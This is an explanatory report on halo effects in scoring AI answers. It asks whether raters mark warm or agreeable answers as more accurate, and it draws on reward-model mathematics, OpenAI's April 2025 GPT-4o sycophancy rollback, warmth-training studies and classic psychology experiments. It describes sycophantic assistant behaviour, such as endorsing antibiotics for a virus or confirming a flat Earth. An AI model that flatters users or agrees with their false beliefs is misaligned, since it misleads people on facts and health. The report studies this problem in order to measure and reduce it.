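# Halo effects in scoring AI answers: does liking an agreeable answer raise its accuracy score?

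## How AI answers are scored, and what a halo effect would do to the scores

Many of the questions people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT have no answer key, so the companies that build them use raters to score the answers. A rater may be an annotator (a paid third party who reads the exchange), a user (the person the assistant is advising), or an AI judge (a language model that scores another model's answers). Raters often give separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and tone. The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression, or of one striking quality, to influence the scores for other qualities. Thorndike (1920) named it after noticing it in people's ratings of one another. If it also affects ratings of AI answers, a rater who likes an answer will score it as more accurate than it is. Developers train assistants on these scores, so the assistants could learn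 to please people even when that makes their answers less accurate.

### One message and two answers

Suppose a user writes that she has a heavy cold and plans to take antibiotics left over from last winter because she thinks they will kill the virus. She is wrong, because antibiotics act on bacteria, not viruses. One answer praises her for looking after herself and assures her that the tablets will deal with the virus. The other sympathises, explains her mistake, and suggests rest and fluids. A rater gives each answer a separate score from 1 to 7 on each of four criteria: accuracy, candour, helpfulness and tone.

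Accuracy and candour overlap in this case, but an answer can be accurate without being candid. Accuracy means that the statements in an answer are true, while candour means saying what is true and relevant even when it is unwelcome. An answer that wished the user well and recommended soup would contain nothing false and could fairly earn a good mark for accuracy. It should score near the bottom for candour, because it would say nothing to stop her taking the tablets.

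The case also has a ground truth, a check of correctness that does not depend on the rater's impression, because the rater can use any pharmacology textbook to confirm what antibiotics do. A careful rater therefore gives the agreeing answer 1 for accuracy and perhaps 6 for tone. If a rater gives it 3 for accuracy because it was pleasant to read, the two extra points are error.

### True and illusory halo

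Similar marks across several criteria do not prove that anything has gone wrong. In *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, a study of how examiners mark language tests, Eckes and Jin (2022) distinguish true halo from illusory halo. True halo is correlation between scores that exists because the qualities really go together. The correcting answer's sentence about viruses makes it both accurate and candid, so a flawless rater would mark it high on both. Illusory halo is correlation that the rater adds beyond what the qualities themselves share. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988) similarly defines the halo effect as an overestimate of the true correlation among the qualities.

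A table of marks alone doesn't separate true halo from illusory halo. The review *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) found past research confused enough to propose a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied studies. This report is about criterion bleed, which is illusory halo between named criteria, specifically when an answer's agreement or friendliness changes its score for accuracy or candour.

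Eckes and Jin describe three ways a halo effect might arise, drawn from earlier work by Fisicaro and Lance. A rater may let a general impression influence every score, so one who likes an answer because it agrees with them scores it higher on every criterion. One salient feature, such as a compliment in the opening line, may dominate the scores. Or the rater may fail to keep the criteria apart and treat "accuracy" as another word for "good answer". The cause matters when choosing a fix, because a clearer definition of accuracy should help a rater who has misread the word, but it is less clear that it would help one who understands the word and is swayed by liking the answer.

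### Why warmth and agreement need separate names

The two answers about the cold differ in more than one respect. The first is warmer, and it also takes the user's side. Warmth is friendliness and care in an answer's manner. Agreeableness is how far an answer sides with the person it addresses, whatever the facts. Either can occur without the other, as four possible replies to the same message show:

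| | Sides with the user | Corrects the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "You look after yourself so well. The tablets will clear that virus." | "That sounds miserable. Antibiotics won't touch a virus, though, so rest instead." |
| **Curt** | "Yes. Take them. They kill the virus." | "No. Antibiotics do not work on viruses." |

If a rater scores a warm, agreeing reply as more accurate than it deserves compared with a reply that is neither, the warmth or the agreement could be responsible. Rewarding warmth teaches an assistant to be friendly, which need not make it wrong, but rewarding agreement when the user holds a false belief teaches it to repeat that belief.

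Existing tests can score a considerate tone as deference. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) examined evaluations of "social sycophancy", which count validation and positivity as possible signs of improper deference. They made human-written replies more receptive, meaning more considerate in engaging with the other person's view, without changing the conclusions. The evaluations then classified the replies as more sycophantic. Isley and colleagues also made language models substantially more receptive without making them defer more on substance.

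Ordinary training may not keep warmth and agreement apart, however. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote assistants' replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content, and trained five models on the result. Across four sets of factual questions, the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief in the question. "Cold" versions of three of the models, trained on direct and neutral rewrites, did about as well as the originals or better. The warm versions' failures look a lot like the agreeing answer about the cold. In one example, a user who feels low says that the Earth is flat, and the model responds with sympathy and confirmation. Answers taken straight from such models will therefore tend to combine warmth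 with agreement, and an experimenter who wants to study their separate effects on raters probably has to write the missing combinations.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when the evidence does not support it. If our user had written that antibiotics were useless for her cold, an answer that agreed with her would have been correct, not sycophantic. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence from pressure. An honest adviser should give weight to a user's explanation of how a drug moves through the body, which is evidence, but not to "As a doctor, you should agree with me," which is pressure.

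A reader may not be able to tell from the wording of a single answer which of these produced the agreement. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing the user's stated opinion from the message, collecting new answers, and having an AI judge score whether the substance has changed. In the example of the cold, one would delete her remark about killing the virus and ask only whether to take the leftover tablets. If the assistant now advises against taking them, her opinion produced the earlier agreement.

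### How a mark becomes a training signal

The oldest and simplest thing to ask of a rater is a holistic score, which is either one overall mark or one choice between two answers. A developer collects many such choices and fits a reward model, a second model that takes an answer and returns a number predicting how well raters would like it. In the usual statistical form, the gap between the two numbers determines the predicted probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

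P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer answer A is one half. If A scores 2 points higher, the probability is about 88 per cent. The data do not include raters' reasons for their choices. If raters pick answers that agree with the user somewhat more often than the facts warrant, as preference data suggest they do, the reward model will tend to score answers higher for agreeing, whether the raters misjudged the accuracy or noticed the error and liked the answer anyway.

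In the next step, optimisation, the assistant writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over many rounds, even a modest preference in the scores for one kind of answer can lead the assistant to give that kind habitually.

The alternative is decomposition, which replaces the holistic score with separate scores for several criteria. The developer then combines these, usually as a weighted sum. Gaebler and colleagues wrote 329 criteria based on Claude's constitution, a document by the AI company Anthropic describing how its model Claude should behave. They kept 89 that varied usefully in their experiments. An AI judge scored each candidate answer on all 89, and the weighted total was the reward. For each prompt, they then trained the assistant on the candidate with the highest total. A small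 difference in scores can therefore decide which answer an assistant learns from.

### Approval without quality: the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, showed what can happen when approval and quality diverge. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

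OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the favourable numbers.

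A thumbs-up is a holistic score. Nobody asked those users whether the answers were accurate, so their clicks cannot show a halo effect, in which liking an answer changes a user's view of its accuracy. They may have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it anyway. The episode does show that a developer can optimise for approval and get plenty of it, yet still end up with a worse assistant.

It also slightly complicates the case for decomposition. OpenAI was already combining separate signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers, but still got the balance between them wrong.

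### What developers hope to gain from separate criteria

Much of the appeal of decomposing a score into named criteria is that a developer can read the weights and see what is being rewarded. A preference label, as Gaebler and colleagues point out, records which answer won but not why. When they estimated weights from the rankings of one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution guiding those rankings discourages sycophancy. That incentive would have been hard to find in an ordinary reward model, but here they could see the weight and change it.

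Separate scores may also distinguish failures that a single score combines. Mohsin and colleagues argue that one overall reward fails to distinguish an assistant that abandons a correct answer under pressure from one that ignores the evidence it was given. They replace it with five terms, covering resistance to pressure, fidelity to the supplied evidence, consistency of position, avoidance of empty agreement, and factual correctness. Most of these terms are computed by automatically comparing the model's answer with one it gave without pressure. They therefore differ from a rater's accuracy score, and success with them would not show that raters' accuracy scores are free of halo effects.

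A third hope is that asking only whether an answer's statements are true will stop raters from counting friendliness, which they can legitimately consider when asked which answer is better. Some designs separate the accuracy question more than others. A rater may fill in all four marks on one form, or go through the answer once for each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses the second arrangement for its main results with AI judges, and cites the risk of halo effects as a reason. A developer can also give each criterion to a different rater, although the one scoring accuracy will still read any compliments in the answer. Eckes and Jin describe evidence from essay marking that using separate raters may reduce illusory halo but costs more, and they add that several raters can still respond to the same striking feature.

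All of this depends on the accuracy mark measuring accuracy. Let A be the accuracy mark that an answer deserves, let G be 1 if the answer sides with the user and 0 if it does not, and let b be the number of points by which agreement inflates the mark. The rater then writes down A + bG. If the developer weights the accuracy mark by w and gives agreement a weight v of its own, the part of the reward that comes from these two is

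w(A + bG) + vG = wA + (v + wb)G

Setting v to zero gives agreement no weight of its own, but an answer still earns a bonus of wb for agreeing. Doubling w, the weight on accuracy, doubles that bonus. A penalty on agreement could cancel it, but a developer would need to know b to set the penalty correctly, and too large a penalty would punish the assistant for agreeing with users who are right.

As an invented example, suppose b is 1.5. The answer that corrects the user about her cold deserves a 6, because it gets a detail wrong about how long colds last. The answer that flatly agrees with her deserves a 1 and receives a 2.5, so it still scores lower. Now add an answer saying that antibiotics do not work on viruses, but that her cold sounds bad enough to be bacterial, so she may as well take them. If it deserves a 5, it receives a 6.5 and scores highest. A halo effect of this size would do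 little to raise blatant falsehoods above good answers, but it would raise tactful answers that are partly wrong, which are harder to catch.

So b matters a good deal. Do people or AI judges give agreeable or warm answers higher marks for accuracy and candour than those answers deserve? If they do, does decomposition prevent this, or does it leave the developer with the same bias under a more reassuring label?

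## How to tell a leak from a real correlation

A developer with a large table of scores may notice that answers that side with the user also get higher marks for accuracy. The raters may be inflating those marks, or the users may be right most of the time. Either would produce the same correlation, so the developer needs more information to tell them apart. Which information will help depends on why the marks rise together, and there are at least four possible reasons.

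### Why the marks might rise together

Agreeableness and accuracy may really be correlated in the answers being scored. If most users have their facts right, an assistant that agrees with them will usually be accurate, and even a flawless rater's scores for the two qualities would be correlated. This real correlation is called true halo. Its size and even its sign depend on which answers are scored. If a developer picks prompts in which users state misconceptions, agreeing with the user is nearly always a mistake, so the true correlation is negative.

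A rater may also share the user's false belief. An annotator who thinks that antibiotics kill viruses will give a 6 for accuracy to the answer that endorses the leftover tablets, and would also give a 6 to a rude answer making the same claim. The score is wrong and favours the agreeing answer, but the cause is the annotator's ignorance rather than a halo effect from liking the answer. This is a particular problem when the rater is the user, because the user holds the false belief.

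In the central sense of halo, the rater's liking for an answer raises every mark they give it. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* separates two versions of this. A person's overall attitude may change what they believe about an object's attributes, or it may change only the rating they write down. If a friend asked whether the tablets work, a rater whose beliefs had changed would repeat the error, while one who had only inflated the rating might not. *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models of Halo Rater* (Lance, LaPointe and Stewart, 1994) describes an earlier comparison in which a general impression explained halo errors better than two other proposed mechanisms, a single salient feature and a failure to keep the criteria apart. That comparison also raised the possibility that the best explanation depends on the rating context, which the 1994 study set out to test.

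Finally, a rater may treat tone as evidence of correctness. Someone who can't check the pharmacology might reason that a writer who was so careful with the user's feelings was probably careful with the facts too. The rater can reason this way without liking the answer, and there is a respectable argument for giving some extra trust to a source that agrees with you. It still counts as a halo effect here, because a quality other than accuracy has changed the accuracy score.

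Even when warmth is a valid cue to accuracy, a rater who relies on it can exaggerate the correlation between them. Suppose the two correlate at 0.2 in some set of answers, and a rater who knows nothing about the subject scores accuracy purely by warmth. Her scores may be the best guesses she can make, but they correlate perfectly with warmth rather than at 0.2.

| Why the marks rise together | Is it halo? | What should reduce it |
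|---|---|---|
| Agreeable answers really are more accurate | True halo, not an error | Nothing needs reducing |
| The rater shares the user's false belief | No, a factual error | Screening or informing raters |
| Liking the answer lifts every mark | Yes, illusory halo | Removing the tone before scoring |
| The rater treats tone or agreement as evidence | Yes, illusory halo | Letting raters check the facts |

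### A model of the leak

A little algebra shows how far a leak can distort a correlation. Let a be an answer's true accuracy and w its agreeableness (a quality of the answer now, not a weight in a reward). Put both on scales with variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. A rater gives the answer an accuracy mark A:

A = a + λw + e

Here λ is the leak, which is how much the mark rises when agreeableness goes up by one standard deviation and true accuracy stays the same. The last term, e, is noise from slips, moods and misreadings unrelated to a or w.

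The covariance of A with w has one part from the true correlation and one from the leak, which gives ρ + λ. The variance of A is 1 + λ² + 2λρ + var e. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of A (the standard deviation of w is 1) gives the correlation that a developer would observe:

corr(A, w) = (ρ + λ) / √(1 + λ² + 2λρ + var e)

Suppose agreeable answers are actually slightly less accurate, with ρ = −0.2, and let λ = 0.5 and var e = 0.5. The numerator is 0.3 and the denominator is √1.55, or about 1.245, so the observed correlation is about +0.24, which has the opposite sign to the true one. A developer who trusted the marks would conclude that agreeable answers tend to be more accurate.

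Collecting more ratings, the usual remedy for unreliable ones, does not remove the leak. Averaging the marks of n independent raters divides the variance of the noise by n but leaves λ unchanged, because the raters all lean the same way. If they differ in how much they leak, the average leak remains. The correlation rises to 0.28 with five raters and approaches 0.3/√1.05, or about 0.29, with a very large number, so adding raters makes the developer more confident in a misleading correlation.

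The formula also shows that the observed correlation alone cannot establish whether there is a leak. If raters have no leak but agreeableness and accuracy truly correlate at +0.3, the same noise gives an observed correlation of 0.3/√1.5, which is again about 0.24. A leak of 0.2 combined with a true correlation of −0.2 gives an observed correlation of exactly zero, so finding no correlation does not rule out a leak.

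Comparing the observed correlation with the true one is better, but noise can still hide a leak. If ρ = 0.8, λ = 0.2 and var e = 1, the observed correlation is about 0.65. This is lower than the true correlation, so the raters seem to be separating the qualities too much, even though one is leaking into the score for the other. Something similar seems to have happened in psychology, where several studies reported "negative halo error", meaning that ratings correlated less than the true qualities did. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed data from two of these studies and found support for the explanation that the ratings had positive halo but were also inaccurate.

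The correlations between qualities in people's ratings don't closely match the true correlations either. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations varied widely. These differences had a small effect on the correlations in the ratings, and the effect was reliable only when the differences were extreme.

### Checking the marks against ground truth

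A developer who can establish each answer's true accuracy can check whether, among equally accurate answers, the more agreeable ones get higher marks. Statisticians call this partialling out accuracy. They remove from both the marks and agreeableness whatever true accuracy predicts, then correlate what remains. In the worked example, the partial correlation is about +0.57. The raw correlation is only +0.24 because the negative relationship between true accuracy and agreeableness offsets part of the leak. Regressing the marks on both a and w recovers λ, which is 0.5.

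This works only if the ground truth is good. Fact-checkers make mistakes, and a right-or-wrong key treats a slightly wrong answer like a dangerous one. Let r be the reliability of the check, the share of its variation that reflects true accuracy. The regression then estimates the leak as

λ + ρ(1 − r) / (1 − rρ²)

Suppose there is no leak, but agreeable answers really are more accurate, with ρ = 0.5. A check with reliability 0.8 still produces an apparent leak of about 0.13, and one with reliability 0.9 produces about 0.06. The imperfect check removes only part of the true halo, and the rest looks like bias. When ρ is negative, the error has the opposite sign and hides part of a real leak. Cole and Preacher (2014) examined published path analyses, which estimate how several measured variables affect one another, and warned that reliabilities as high as 0.80 or even 0.90 can be cause for concern.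 They found no attempt to correct for measurement error in any of the articles they examined.

Even a perfect check would not solve the problem of shared false beliefs. Raters who share the user's false belief will score agreeing answers too high at every level of true accuracy, so their mistakes end up in the estimate of λ. One way to deal with this is to ask raters the factual question before they see any answers, then analyze separately those who got it right.

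A related test compares an annotator's errors on several criteria. The error on each criterion, such as accuracy or helpfulness, is the mark an answer received minus the mark it deserves. An annotator who gives a pleasant answer 3 for accuracy when it deserves 1, and 5 for helpfulness when it deserves 3, has overmarked it by two points on both. If these errors tend to be correlated across many answers, a common impression probably influenced both marks. Researchers have used residual correlations of this kind to measure halo in essay scoring.

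But the test needs a deserved mark for every criterion, and the analyst can't look one up for tone. If the analyst uses the average of other raters' marks instead, any leak common to all of them becomes part of the "deserved" mark, and the test can't detect it. The analyst also has to subtract each rater's general harshness, because a strict rater who marks everything down by a point will produce correlated errors without being swayed by any particular answer.

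### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

To demonstrate halo, Thorndike compared the correlations he observed with his own judgement of the real figure. In one set of ratings of aviation officers, the observed correlations averaged .67, while he thought the real figure could hardly exceed .40. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, thought this was not enough. A high correlation between two ratings might mean that the traits are similar, or that the same method of measurement has affected both ratings. They argued that separating these explanations requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

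Campbell and Fiske start from the premise that every score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. A peer's rating of someone's intelligence reflects that person's intelligence and also whatever affects peer ratings in general, such as whether the peer likes them. If two traits correlate much more strongly when the same method measures both than when different methods do, the excess comes from the method. Campbell and Fiske treat halo as one case of this.

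One of their examples reanalyses data on 166 people whose intelligence and effort had been measured by peer ratings and by objective means. The correlations were:

| | Rated intelligence | Rated effort | Objective intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rated effort** | .66 | | |
| **Objective intelligence** | .46 | .29 | |
| **Objective effort** | .46 | .40 | .10 |

Objective measures of intelligence and effort correlated at only .10, but peers' ratings of the two correlated at .66. That gap is the sign of halo. The ratings had some validity, since rated intelligence correlated at .46 with objective intelligence. But rated intelligence correlated just as well with objective effort, so it is hard to say which of the two the peers were rating.

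Campbell and Fiske set out four conditions for sound measures. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. They should correlate more than measures that share neither trait nor method, and more than measures of different traits by the same method. The traits should also show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used. Most of the published examples they collected did badly on these conditions, and method usually accounted for more of the variation than the traits did.

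For AI answers, the traits would be accuracy and agreeableness, and one method would be annotators' marks. The other method could be a fact-check to measure accuracy and a mechanical comparison of the answer's conclusion with the user's stated opinion to measure agreeableness. If the annotators' two marks correlate at +0.24 and the independent measures at −0.2, the annotators' marking has raised the correlation.

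A second annotator could serve as the second method, and annotators are easy to hire. Campbell and Fiske allow that each rater might count as a method, but they cite a large 1937 study in which one rater's marks for different traits tended to agree more than different raters' marks for the same trait. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers applied similar logic to student essays in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*. Four groups of raters each scored a single criterion, a fifth group scored several, and a sixth gave holistic scores. The researchers found evidence of illusory halo when one rater gave several scores, and they could distinguish at most two qualities in the whole set of criteria.

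This comparison detects only the part of the halo that is peculiar to each rater. In the model above, the leak depends on the answer's agreeableness, which every rater can see. Taking the accuracy mark from one annotator and the agreeableness mark from another would still give +0.24, provided both judge agreeableness well, so the comparison would show no halo. Campbell and Fiske make the general point that correlations between methods also rise when the methods are not independent. If the same compliment slightly sways every rater, the second method has to be one that compliments cannot affect.

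Later researchers turned the matrix into formal statistical models, with mixed results. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists three problems: some models fail to converge, the distinction between traits and methods is unclear, and researchers don't agree on how to specify the models. The paper proposes an extension that keeps the original guidelines.

### Changing the tone and keeping the facts

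An experimenter can avoid much of this by writing two versions of an answer that make the same claims in different tones, and assigning raters to them at random. True accuracy is the same in both versions, so the average difference in accuracy marks is λ times the difference in warmth, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how accurate the answer is.

Agreement is harder to vary, because an answer that stops agreeing with the user usually has to say something different. Researchers can instead keep the answer the same and change the user's message. "Antibiotics do not work on viruses" corrects a user who plans to take the leftover tablets and agrees with one who has decided against them. If annotators score the same sentence as more accurate in the second case, agreement has raised the score. Annotators are randomly assigned to one version or the other, so both groups hold much the same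 beliefs about antibiotics, and those beliefs cannot explain the difference.

On its own, this design does not separate liking an answer from treating its tone as evidence of accuracy. To help separate them, the experimenter could let some raters look up the facts, or tell them that a coin toss decided the tone. Either change should remove most of the reason to use tone as a cue, so any remaining effect would more likely come from a general impression of the answer.

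All of this depends on the two versions having the same content, and rewriting for tone can easily change length, confidence or detail. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, built pairs that nearly meet this requirement. They had a model write an empathetic and a non-empathetic reply to each question from the same reference answer, with similar length and content. Annotators rated only how empathetic the replies were, so the ratings do not measure a leak into accuracy, but another experimenter could ask annotators to rate the accuracy of pairs made in the same way.

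### Can warmth really make answers less accurate?

The worked example's negative ρ assumes that warm answers are sometimes less accurate than others. The best reason to take that assumption seriously is the warmth-training study by Ibrahim and colleagues. The researchers trained five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o, on warm rewrites of 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites, and the researchers checked 50 of them against the originals. They then compared each model before training with the same model after two passes through the data.

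The tests had 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on disinformation. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong across the tasks. Warm training raised the error rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. In a summary of the work, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it is fascinating how coughing can sometimes bring relief.

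Training can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of three larger models on the same conversations. After cold training, errors rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones across all conditions, and the difference was significant in 79 per cent of them.

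Shi and colleagues object that the study lacked a control trained on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. They added one, using 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training on the original replies lowered test scores about as much as training on the warm ones. Llama lost 9 points on the misconceptions test either way, while a DeepSeek model lost 14 points on general knowledge with the original replies and 5 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the lower scores is the mismatch between chatty training data and factual tests, rather than warmth.

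I think "not the root cause" goes further than their own results allow.

Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training, cut its score on general knowledge from 73 to 62 per cent, so a mismatch in training data cannot explain that drop. The same researchers also trained the three models on a smaller dataset that matched the tests. The factual losses mostly disappeared, but on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, all three models did worse after uniformly warm training than after training with a tone suited to each task. Llama lost 23 points with uniformly warm training and 8 with the task-suited tone. These models were small, though, and the small Llama was the one that showed general damage in the original study. The cold-trained controls on larger models still point to warmth as the cause, although cold replies are also more concise, and Ibrahim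 and colleagues accept that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

The relationship is not fixed. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training models for warmth using a persona low in agreeableness. Warmth rose in every model and safety improved, but general knowledge fell modestly. Safety there means refusing harmful requests, which is not the same as correcting a user's mistake, but the result suggests that a developer can train warmth without also training compliance.

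A rough conversion puts the warmth study on the scale of the model. Mix equal numbers of warm and original answers, and suppose that 20 per cent of the mixture is wrong. A gap of 7.43 points then amounts to a correlation of about −0.09 between warmth and accuracy, so the −0.2 in the worked example is on the high side. (GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, with human checks on a sample, and if it was lenient towards warm answers the true figure is somewhat more negative.)

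Even a small negative correlation changes what a developer can infer from raters' marks. The observed correlation is positive only when the true correlation ρ plus the leak λ is above zero. If annotators scored that mixture and gave the warmer answers higher marks for accuracy, the leak would have to be larger than 0.09, whatever the noise, and some of it could still come from raters who share the users' mistakes. A developer can infer this only if someone has measured the true correlation for the answers being scored. In a dataset that combines strong and weak models, the true correlation might well be positive, because the stronger models could be both friendlier and more often right.

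## Experiments and field studies of halo in ratings of people

Most of what psychologists know about halo comes from studies of people judging other people, such as officers, teachers and employees. Thorndike usually gets credit for discovering it, although some histories trace it to *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* (1907), in which F. L. Wells had graders judge writing. Thorndike's best-known evidence came from the US Army.

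### Thorndike's officers

The army had its officers rate their subordinates on physical qualities, intelligence, leadership, personal qualities such as loyalty and dependability, and general value to the service. Officers had instructions to rate each quality independently. One flight commander rated 137 aviation cadets, and his marks for intelligence correlated at .51 with those for physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. For the next three raters Thorndike studied, marks for physique correlated on average at .31 with those for intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character.

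Thorndike called these correlations "too high and too even". They were too high because a cadet's build has little to do with his mind. Their evenness is perhaps more telling, because intelligence ought to correlate much more closely with leadership than with physique, yet in the flight commander's marks the two correlations differ by only .07. We would expect so small a difference if the commander based all his marks on a single opinion of each cadet.

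Eight raters marked aviation officers on flying skill and gave them a general rating, and the average correlation between the two was .67. Thorndike thought this was also too high, because he considered flying a highly specialised ability that should be only loosely related to an officer's overall worth. He found the same pattern in ratings of 129 teachers, and concluded that raters could not judge each of a person's qualities separately.

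This evidence is weak because he estimated the real correlations himself. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, went further and argued that correlational studies cannot even show that the effect exists. Ratings of looks and likeability could correlate because good-looking people really are pleasanter on average, or because a rater's tastes in looks and personality happen to favour the same people. They imagine a football player who likes hearty men and admires brawn, and a drama student who likes wit and admires a lean, ascetic look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likeability and looks will correlate, though neither judgement has influenced the other.

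### The warm lecturer and the cold one

Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know how strong the halo effect could be. In the weak form, people who like someone fill in what they don't know about him favorably, or read an ambiguous trait kindly, so that "impetuous" sounds charming in a friendly man and alarming in an angry one. In the strong form, liking someone changes how people judge things they can see and hear for themselves. The strong form matters more for AI answers, because a rater can read the whole answer.

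To test it, Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews, each about seven minutes long, with the same psychology instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly pronounced accent. In one he said that he enjoyed discussion with students and set papers that they seemed to like. In the other he said that he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Nisbett and Wilson showed each version to half of a group of 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan. They told the students that the study was about whether ratings based on a short video resemble those of students who had taken the whole course.

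The students rated how much they would like the teacher on an eight-point scale, then said how appealing or irritating they would find his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Average liking was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, while the great majority of the cold group disliked it.

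Nisbett and Wilson reported these differences as t values, which measure a gap against the uncertainty in it. With two equal groups, they convert roughly into standard deviations:

| Rating | t | Gap between groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 8.62 | 1.59 |
| Appearance | 4.71 | 0.87 |
| Mannerisms | 4.06 | 0.75 |
| Accent | 3.78 | 0.70 |

So the attribute ratings changed about half as much as the liking ratings. These effects are large, but so was the manipulation, and few pairs of AI answers will differ in charm as much as these two interviews did.

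The instructor may have actually looked better in the warm version, for example because he smiled more. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms differed only trivially between versions (t below 1 for both). If visual differences had caused the whole gap in appearance ratings, a group of that size should have produced a t of about 2.5. The result is therefore strong evidence that visual differences don't explain the whole gap, but weaker evidence that they contributed nothing. Because the films were silent, the check can't show whether his accent differed between versions.

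Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the original students whether liking the teacher had influenced their other ratings. Most said it had not, and the rest were about as likely to think it had lowered their ratings as raised them. They asked another 56 the reverse, whether his attributes had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said his looks, mannerisms and accent had all made them like him less. They had the direction backwards, or at least mostly so. Nisbett and Wilson concede that his attributes might have been unattractive all along, in which case the cold group was partly right and the warm group wrong. When questioned further, most students stuck to their denials, some heatedly. One woman insisted that she had judged his appearance before he began to speak.

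This result is hard to apply to accuracy scores because the students rated the appeal of each attribute, and appeal has no ground truth. A student who found the accent more grating in a rude man may have reported her reaction accurately. The experiment is good evidence that liking a person affects ratings of attributes the rater can observe directly, but it doesn't show whether liking also makes people misjudge matters of fact.

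### An essay with a photograph attached

Landy and Sigall's *Beauty Is Talent* (1974) is closer to the scoring of AI answers, because its raters had a text to read. Sixty male undergraduates each evaluated an essay supposedly written by a female student. Some got a well-written essay and some a poor one. A third of the men saw a photograph of an attractive woman as the author, a third saw an unattractive woman, and a third saw no photograph. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average marks for quality were:

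| | Attractive photograph | No photograph | Unattractive photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good essay** | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| **Poor essay** | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Each row used the same text, so any difference between columns came from the photograph or from chance. With sixty men across six combinations, each average comes from only about ten men, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

The gap between the scores with the attractive and unattractive photographs was about three times as large for the poor essay (2.5 points) as for the good one (0.8). Most of it came from the unattractive photograph. Compared with no photograph, it lowered the good essay's score by 0.7 points and the poor essay's by 2.0, while the attractive photograph raised them by 0.1 and 0.5. If tone affects the scores of AI answers in the same way, a curt correction might lose more points than a charming error gains.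 An experiment would need to include neutral answers, as well as warm and cold ones, to measure the two effects separately.

The good essay scored higher than the poor one whichever photographs accompanied them. But its lead was 1.9 points without photographs and only 0.7 when the good essay came with the unattractive photograph and the poor essay with the attractive one. If the essays had been closer in quality, the photographs might well have reversed their order.

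Nisbett and Wilson thought this study supported the strong form of halo, since the essay contained everything the men needed to judge it. They added that it was not strictly a halo experiment, because it varied a single attribute instead of a general impression, and measured a person's work instead of another attribute. These differences don't make the study less relevant to AI answers, because a single striking quality, such as a compliment, could also affect an answer's mark. The role of taste in judging essays is a stronger reason for caution. The men may also have used the photograph as evidence, however poor, about the writer.

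### Does it help to warn raters?

Thorndike's officers showed a halo effect even though the army had instructed them to rate each quality independently. Warnings might still help if raters do not notice that liking has changed their marks. Wetzel, Wilson and Kort (1981) tested this directly in *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed* and found that warning raters did not prevent the effect.

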